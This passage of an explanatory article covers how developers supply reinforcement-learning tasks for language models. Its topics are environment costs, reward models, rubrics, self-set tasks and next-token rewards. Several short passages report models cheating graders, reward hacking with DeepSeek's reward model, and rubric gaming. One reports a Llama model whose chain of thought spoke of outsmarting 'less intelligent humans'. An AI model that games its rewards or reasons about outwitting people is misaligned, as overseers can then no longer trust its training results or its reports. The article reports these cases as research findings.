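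Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this for Epoch AI's newsletter, some from AI developers and others from start-ups that build training tasks. Several wanted the model to solve a new task in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. One suggested including some tasks that the model never solves, because they may come within reach after training on easier ones. The same person might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The model can still learn from such a task, since almost every group of 16 attempts would contain both right and wrong answers, but a harder task is presumably a better use of the compute.

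Some experiments have needed very few training problems. In 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reported that training on a single problem raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same score it reached with 1,200 problems. The result fits elicitation well, since one problem can't teach a model much mathematics but may be enough to change how it answers. It provides little evidence about whether one problem, or 1,200, would be enough to get a model to solve Olympiad problems that it almost always fails.

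### The price of a task

DeepSeek collected contest questions that already existed, but developers now also want models to do office work and write software, which requires task environments that someone has to build. Barber and Denain describe, for example, a copy of Excel in which the model must make a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks. In programming, each task often has its own environment.

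A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000. At those prices, 208,000 tasks would cost $42 million to $416 million, at least 200 times what DeepSeek spent on computing for R1-Zero.

Compute for these tasks is also expensive, though. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's run cost about $1 per question. Agents take longer on a task than R1-Zero took on a contest problem, and developers may run larger models and more attempts. Saving money on a $200 task can be a mistake, because a faulty task can waste the $2,400 spent on compute.

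Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, ignoring the cost of the environments themselves. Wing, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects its spending to grow three to five times into 2026. Even five times $50 million would be only a quarter of $1 billion. The figures may still be compatible, because Wing counts only outside suppliers in two fields and the larger sum was still under discussion.

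Either sum is small next to the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026, so money alone doesn't explain the shortage of good tasks. The interviewees found that managing task writers and checking their work was harder than finding experts. Contractors may have a language model do the work, and many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Graders also have to be revised repeatedly before models stop finding ways to cheat them.

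Reinforcement learning has thus replaced a shortage of text with a shortage of tasks. The new shortage is easier to relieve, since a company can commission a million tasks but can't commission another internet's worth of text. But the tasks have to cover what the developer wants the model to do. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that what a model learns from them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. This is consistent with the mixed results on transfer from mathematics.

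### Grading without an answer key

A program can check a sum but not the quality of an essay. For tasks like essay writing, DeepSeek used a reward model to train R1. To make training data for the reward model, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare 66,000 pairs of answers. Each pair was compared four times, with the answers in random order so that DeepSeek-V3 wouldn't favour whichever came first. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones.

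Even with these precautions, DeepSeek used the reward model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training with it led to reward hacking. Unlike a contest problem's answer key, a reward model in effect gets worse with use, because training increasingly favors answers that it scores too highly.

Many developers now give a grading model a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain. A rubric for a medical question might include mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and recommending urgent care. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On a benchmark of medical conversations, models trained with rubrics did roughly 30% better, in relative terms, than models trained with a grader that gave each answer only an overall score.

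A rubric makes the grader's job easier because each item is close to a yes-or-no question. People are still needed, because someone has to know what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics, but guided them with reference answers from experts or stronger models. People then contribute a description of a good answer, which is less than a full demonstration but more than a number in an answer key. A model can also learn to mention every item in the rubric without giving good advice.

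### Models that set their own tasks

If a model could write its own questions, the supply would be unlimited. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model invent short programming tasks and solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one of these from the others, such as what a program returns for the input 7. Running the program gives the right answer, so the method needs no answer key.

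The model also earns a reward for setting good tasks. If it solves a proposed task in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task earns no reward if the model always or never solves it, and among the remaining tasks, harder ones earn more. Task difficulty therefore rises with the model's ability, much as an opponent's strength does in self-play.

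The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model on mathematics and programming tests by 10 points. It raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 6 points and that of a 14-billion-parameter model by 13. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen questions. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work without questions from humans in a field where a computer can check an answer by running it.

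The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage. Alibaba had already pretrained the model on trillions of tokens, including much code. Larger models gained more, which suggests that the method depends on what a model already knows. Since some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, part of the gain may also come from existing abilities that almost any training would have brought out. A Llama model trained with the method produced a chain of thought about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", which the team called an "uh-oh moment". Because people hadn't chosen the tasks, no one had checked what they might encourage.

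*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, where no program can supply the answer. One copy of a model writes questions, and another answers each one several times. The most common answer is treated as correct. The copy that writes questions receives the highest reward when half of the answers match it. This training raised the scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on general reasoning tests.

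The method's weakness is that it uses the model's most common answer as the answer key. That answer was right for 79% of the questions in the first round but only 63% by the third, when the questions had become harder. The method also favors questions that split the model's answers, and the majority is least reliable on those. If 8 of 16 answers agree on a wrong result, GRPO gives those 8 an advantage of +1 and the other 8, including any correct ones, −1. Without an outside check, the model can therefore become more consistent and still be wrong.

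### Rewards from ordinary text

Ordinary text can also serve as an answer key. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) had a model reason before predicting the next token of a passage, and rewarded it if the prediction matched the text. This makes any document a source of questions, even in fields where nobody has built a grader.

The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on text from a collection of Olympiad problems. The trained model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting in the usual way, without reasoning. The original model was a distilled version of R1 that had already learned to reason from examples, so the experiment did involve human teaching.

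The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. If the model writes eight chains of thought of 1,000 tokens each to learn from one hidden token, doing this for 1% of DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would require about 1,200 trillion tokens of reasoning, 80 times as much text as the original pretraining used. The team reduced the computation by skipping tokens that a small model could easily predict. Many of the remaining tokens are hard to predict only because the author could have chosen several equally good words, and reasoning can't reveal which one the author picked.

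Nvidia's *RLP* (2025) uses a reward that doesn't depend on an exact match. It measures how much more probable the true next token becomes when the model reasons first. If *c* is a chain of thought and *x* the text so far, the reward for reasoning about the next token *y* is

$$r(c) = \log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

where the second term comes from a slightly older copy of the model that doesn't reason. If reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4, even though the model would still usually predict something else. The method raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model on mathematics and science tests from 42.8% to 61.3%. The model had already seen almost 20 trillion tokens, so the extra stage probably helped it use its knowledge more than it added to it.

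Both methods get more out of existing text, which is useful when new text is scarce, but they still depend on people having written the existing text.

### What a reward can't replace

Reinforcement learning has reduced the need for human-written worked solutions. It can also substitute for some growth in pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scores far higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI achieved that improvement without first having to find much more text.

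How much a model gains from reinforcement learning still depends on its pretraining. Shen and colleagues' chess models gained more from rewards if they had first been trained on more human games, and Tang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more because they have absorbed more knowledge. If this holds for language models in general, extra text makes reinforcement learning more effective, so developers have a reason to want both more text and more reinforcement learning.

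A reward can't simply replace text, and this is clearest with facts. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 100 possible years for the opening of a certain bridge. It would need about 100 attempts, on average, to guess the right year and earn a reward, while a sentence of a dozen tokens could state the year. Whoever wrote the answer key also had to learn the year, most likely from a text.

Successful answers can become training text for the next model. Barber and Denain report that developers already use solutions from task environments this way during mid-training. But the amounts are small so far. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples for R1 contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and the base model's pretraining text was more than 3,000 times as large. Three-quarters of the examples were about mathematics or programming, so they would be a poor substitute for the range of subjects on the web.

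Progress wouldn't stop as soon as new text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers limited to 300 trillion tokens could keep improving their models by making them larger. Before improvement leveled off, they would gain as much as from a hundredfold increase in compute under ideal conditions. Better training methods could extend these gains.

In the longer run, a model can get information that isn't in any text by acting and observing the result. Villalobos and colleagues think this will probably become necessary if AI is to surpass human knowledge of the real world. The easiest way to do this is to run a program, which developers already do on a large scale. A laboratory experiment may take weeks to produce a single result, whereas DeepSeek's programs marked R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers in about eight days.
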